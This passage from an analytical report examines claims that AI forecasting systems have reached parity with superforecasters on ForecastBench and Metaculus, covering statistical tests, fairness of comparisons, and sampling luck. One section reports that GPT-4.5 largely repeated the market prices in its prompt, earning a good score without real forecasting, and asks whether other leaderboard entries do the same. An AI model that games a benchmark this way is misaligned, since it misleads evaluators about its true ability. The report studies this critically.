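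Dataset questions went first. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had slipped back as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called the brief lead "noise in a small sample". A model can enter that leaderboard about ten days after submitting its forecasts, when only its seven-day forecasts can have come due. By July, however, 17 submissions were above the superforecasters there, which is much harder to put down to luck. (They aren't 17 independent successes. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast.)

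On 29 June 2026, Cassi's system became the first AI system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. The entry's name carries the date 10 May, and FRI makes new entries wait 50 days before they join the tournament leaderboard, so the system seems to have passed the superforecasters on the first day it could. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. By 11 August, the system led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

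### What FRI's parity finding means

In July 2026, FRI reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecaster median. The one-sided *p*-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. If Cassi and the superforecaster median were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. None of the four results comes close to ruling out equal accuracy.

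But a test can find no significant difference either because there is none or because the data are too noisy to show it. A *p*-value of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error. If the xAI entries had the worse observed score, which seems likely, the data are compatible with a true deficit nearly three times as large, and also with a small lead.

The comparison on market questions is noisy. Dominus gives 95% intervals for the edge over the market of 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi and 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters. Because Cassi and the superforecasters answered separate questions, none of the noise cancels out, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between them. Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is less than half of that. A true difference would have to be about 0.03 for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The superforecasters' lead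 over the public in 2024 was at most about 0.030 on market questions, and even a gap that large could quite easily go undetected.

To show that two forecasters are equally accurate, FRI would need an equivalence test. It would choose in advance a difference too small to matter, say 0.01, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between -0.01 and 0.01. FRI reported no such test, and with intervals this wide, probably none of the systems would pass one on market questions.

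Still, Cassi's *p*-value corresponds to an overall gap of about a quarter of a standard error, so the best guess is that it and the superforecasters are nearly level. In 2024, the same kind of comparison clearly showed that the superforecasters were ahead. "Likely reached parity" is a fair summary for Cassi, provided "likely" is understood to mean probable but not certain. The case is weaker for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, because systems that are still slightly worse than the superforecasters would also be expected to produce their results.

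FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time". It also says that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

### The planned new round

In the same post, FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It also planned to update the dataset questions and add a type that asks for quantiles, such as the value a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. FRI does not appear to have published results from the new round by early December 2026. After talking to people at FRI, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. For ForecastBench, he cited the July post.

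The announcement doesn't mention repeating the survey of the public. Unless FRI does that too, ForecastBench comparisons with the public will keep relying on the 2024 answers.

In a new round, superforecasters and current AI systems would answer the same questions, so FRI could use a paired test again instead of the chain of intermediate models. The benefit would fade as newer systems arrived, which is why Good Judgment objects that another one-off exercise would only "reset the clock".

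Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in each of its contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest contest, a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus's own scale (*p* = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

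## Are these groups a fair reference point for AI models?

Good Judgment, the main critic of the comparison, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it could lose business if clients decide that AI does the job equally well. It also knows more than most about how superforecasters work, and both it and FRI grew out of Philip Tetlock's research. Good Judgment had no part in designing the July 2024 round. Most of its objections imply that FRI's comparison understates how good superforecasters are, but other people think that it overstates this.

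### Were the superforecasters below their best?

Good Judgment says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, seldom updated their forecasts, and had too many questions to answer in too little time, with too few people on each question. Even in a "bare-bones" job, Good Judgment typically puts 16 or more superforecasters on each question, twice the July 2024 average. It also gives them red teams (people assigned to attack the group's reasoning) and lets them revise their forecasts as news arrives.

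FRI's account of a group stage doesn't quite contradict this, because people may have made little use of it. The published data don't show how much they used it, since the fields that Karger and colleagues list for the superforecaster files don't include when a forecast was entered or whether it was a first or revised answer. Karger and colleagues also don't say whether FRI calculated the median from people's first answers or their last, though last answers seem much more likely. If FRI used first answers, the discussion can have had little effect on the baseline.

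Doubling the number of forecasters would probably have helped only slightly. In Vaticinus Research's figures, the three superforecasters who answered nearly all the market questions averaged 0.102, against 0.087 for the group median. If averaging *n* people's forecasts divides the purely individual part of their error by *n*, and the median behaves much like an average, that part is about 0.017 for one person, 0.002 for eight and 0.001 for sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen would therefore reduce the error by about 0.001, much less than the 0.0047 by which Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions in August 2026.

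Teamwork could matter more. In the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments, teams beat individuals, but Good Judgment doesn't say how large the benefit is, so we can't correct the 2024 scores for it. The 39 superforecasters also already had some of that benefit from the group stage.

The complaint about updating is weaker, because the AI systems can't revise their forecasts either. A contest with continual updating might favour the superforecasters, but software can also easily recheck the news every hour.

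The superforecasters probably performed somewhat below their best. The leading AI systems score about the same as they do, so even a small shortfall could hide a human lead.

### Is it fair to set a crowd against a single model?

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that the comparison put models at a disadvantage. FRI had compared one model's forecasts with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of the crowd's individual members. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

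FRI tried a crowd of models in 2024, combining nine forecasts per question from three models with three prompts each. In Karger and colleagues' results, the best version scored 0.068 on market questions, narrowly ahead of every individual model, including those that had seen the market price, although the crowd had only news articles. But on dataset questions the crowd scored 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%, while the best individual models scored about 0.16. The paper doesn't explain this poor score, which seems too bad to be a normal effect of combining forecasts.

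The objection was much weaker by 2026, because the leading entries were themselves groups of models. Cassi's system uses several, and FRI describes Torchcast's as a combination of its own models and commercial ones. These groups may be less diverse than a human crowd, since language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

The fair comparison depends on what someone wants to know. A company that could hire a panel of superforecasters should compare AI with the panel's median forecast. Someone asking whether AI forecasts as well as a typical superforecaster should use individual scores, which were mostly worse than the median forecast's score. A system that matches the median forecast therefore probably forecasts better than the typical superforecaster, at least under the conditions of July 2024.

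### Do the questions favour machines?

Dataset questions have long histories and clear base rates (how often something has happened before). Good Judgment argues that this gives AI a structural advantage, and FRI concedes that it may. AI developers also now know the question templates, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. A developer can work out how often a chess player's rating rises by 1% in a month and build that rate into the system, but can't look up the answers in advance.

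Karger and colleagues publish the questions, outcomes and human forecasts for use in training AI models. The data include the superforecasters' written reasoning, so a 2026 system may have learned from the forecasters it is compared with. A person could study the same data, but the superforecasters did not have them in July 2024. FRI plans to update the dataset questions, which would temporarily reduce this advantage.

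Good Judgment says that many market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The July question is a fair example, since a forecaster could answer it largely from temperature records and the first weeks of that month. The Messi question is less convincing, because a sports database would contain the answer only afterwards.

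The July 2024 results give this objection mixed support. The split by question type fits it: the superforecasters led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.020 on dataset questions, against 0.033 on market questions. The breakdown by subject in Karger and colleagues fits it less well:

| Subject | Forecasts | Superforecaster median | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | 181 | 0.134 | 0.224 | 0.090 |
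| Politics and governance | 17 | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Arts and recreation | 8 | 0.066 | 0.102 | 0.036 |
| Science and technology | 14 | 0.175 | 0.207 | 0.032 |
| Security and defence | 95 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Sports | 54 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| Healthcare and biology | 48 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Environment and energy | 81 | 0.141 | 0.126 | −0.015 |

The superforecasters' biggest lead was in economics and business, where most questions were about share prices and economic series. Claude did little better there than someone who always answers 50%. Weighted by the number of forecasts, this subject accounts for about four fifths of the superforecasters' total lead. Claude was slightly ahead in environment and energy, which includes the French weather stations, but its lead of 0.015 on 81 forecasts could easily be noise.

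The economics result is less reliable than a count of 181 forecasts suggests, because most of them are forecasts of the same series at several dates, and many share prices move together. The politics figures fit Good Judgment's view that people are better at political judgment, but they are based on only 17 forecasts.

Good Judgment also thinks short horizons suit AI. The 2024 results show no such clear pattern. Claude trailed at 7, 30 and 180 days and led at 90 days, with a score of 0.151 against 0.172.

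In 2024, Claude came closer to the superforecasters on dataset questions than on market questions, but was behind on both. Data-rich questions probably favour AI more now, because current systems can fetch and analyse the full history of each series, while Claude had only a prompt and the latest value. FRI says AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before any did so on market questions.

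Some of the questions may also be poorly suited to comparing AI models with superforecasters. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because weather models do that. Its clients mostly ask about new situations where data are scarce. Beating superforecasters on temperature questions is little evidence that an AI model can answer those clients' questions, and a weather model would be a better comparison for temperature forecasts.

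The line between data and judgment may be less firm than this suggests, though. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long. Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, has a system that read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question. Few human forecasters would have done this, so the AI had data on a question that looked short of data to them. De Neufville has an interest here too, but a year earlier he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

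### Could the models be copying market prices?

GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions in October 2025, and Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Markets are fairly accurate, so this produced a good score without much forecasting. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that FRI hadn't mentioned the problem in its parity post, and that nobody had explored whether the new top models were doing the same.

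The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the models had no advantage there. But if both groups mostly repeated the price, a tie would show very little about their forecasting skill.

In August, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by only copying market prices. Repeating the freeze value on every market question would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9, and repeating the newer price from the due date would have earned 72.3. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.9 or lower. FRI's test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would generally have scored higher by just repeating the price.

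The copying objection therefore seems right about most of the leaderboard, but copying alone can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because a system that only copied would have scored no more than about 72. Cassi's system may still start from the price and adjust it, as at least some superforecasters did. It could also find the same question on a busier platform and use the price there, which is useful research but not the judgment about one-off events that FRI hopes to measure. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so other people can't check whether the system does either.

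Similarity to the market price is weak evidence of copying, because half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would end up close to the market. This could partly explain why, as Dominus reports, one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a point of the price on 67% of questions. GPT-4.5's exact matches are harder to explain this way.

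Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. An AI system did no better than the market, and it cited market trackers in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters' forecast of a cut stayed at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 93% would have had a Brier score of only 0.005. The US central bank makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test is too small to show much about AI forecasting in general.

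### Could one entry have passed by luck?

In February 2026, FRI published the fifth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects comments from the full report. One respondent noted that FRI tests many systems every two weeks and that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

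Good Judgment chose these comments to show that an early AI win wouldn't mean much, although it also quotes a superforecaster who thought that beating the median would be "brutally hard" for AI. The point about luck is still sound. If ten systems are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the best score will, on average, appear better than it is by about 1.5 standard errors. The standard error of Cassi's market score is about 0.009, so the overstatement would be about 0.014. Systems that answer the same questions share much of their luck, which reduces this effect, but even with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, it would be about 0.0075, which is more than Cassi's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters.

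Cassi's system does not fully escape this problem. Dominus argues that it does, because FRI had named it three weeks before his analysis, but FRI singled it out for its place on the leaderboard, which rests on largely the same questions. The superforecasters are more plausibly exempt, since they entered once and FRI had made them the reference point before anyone knew their score.

Luck may well have decided which system came first and whether it finished just above or just below the superforecasters. It could put one or two entries level with them, but it is a poor explanation for systems from three separate organisations now being close to them on the main leaderboard. Cassi's system has also done well elsewhere, finishing sixth of 173 bots in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026.

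### What can "better than the public" mean?

Bastani and colleagues conclude that leading AI systems "now forecast better than non-expert humans". They compared the models with the median of about 49 quick answers per question from a young, international group of paid survey takers.

The public median is more accurate than most of the individual answers behind it, so a system that beats the median would beat the typical participant by more. This makes it fairly safe to say that current AI forecasts better than an untrained person who spends under a minute on each probability.

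The result is much weaker evidence about an interested amateur with a free afternoon, an economist forecasting inflation or the public of any particular country. The public median is especially easy to match on market questions, because a program with no ability to forecast could do so by repeating the displayed market price.

### A fresh comparison at Metaculus

Metaculus picks the ten professionals in its contests for their track record and clear reasoning, and sets them against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same new questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is:

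100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots say 50% and the professionals say 60%, the bots score about −18. Zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
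| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

(The summer interval is an estimate from the published *p*-value of 0.935.)

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals in effect gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did. Metaculus found that lead highly significant (*p* = 0.00001). The difference was about 1% by spring 2026 and about 0.3% by summer. Wilson found no significant change between the last two seasons.

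In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were still ahead "by a large margin". That was true of the results up to mid-2025. About six weeks after Good Judgment made the claim, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, and Metaculus no longer supports the claim.

The design also addresses several of the other objections. Metaculus says that in the spring contest it used each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions, so it compared one group's combined forecast with another's. The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. It chose the bot team by results on separate questions, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the 99 questions that both teams answered. About a third of those 99 required a number or a choice among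 several options, formats ForecastBench doesn't yet use. The bots had one small advantage, because they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days and could have seen later news.

These results make FRI's parity claim considerably more believable, since a quite different method gives nearly the same answer. But they are for a team of bots from different makers, while FRI's claim is about single entries. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and, according to Wilson, six of the top ten in summer, including the first four. The summer interval is also wide enough to allow a professional lead of about six points. The questions resolve within months, so they don't test long-range forecasts.

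The Metaculus professionals may also have had help from AI. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals did so, the bots nearly tied with people assisted by AI, and people working without it might have lost.
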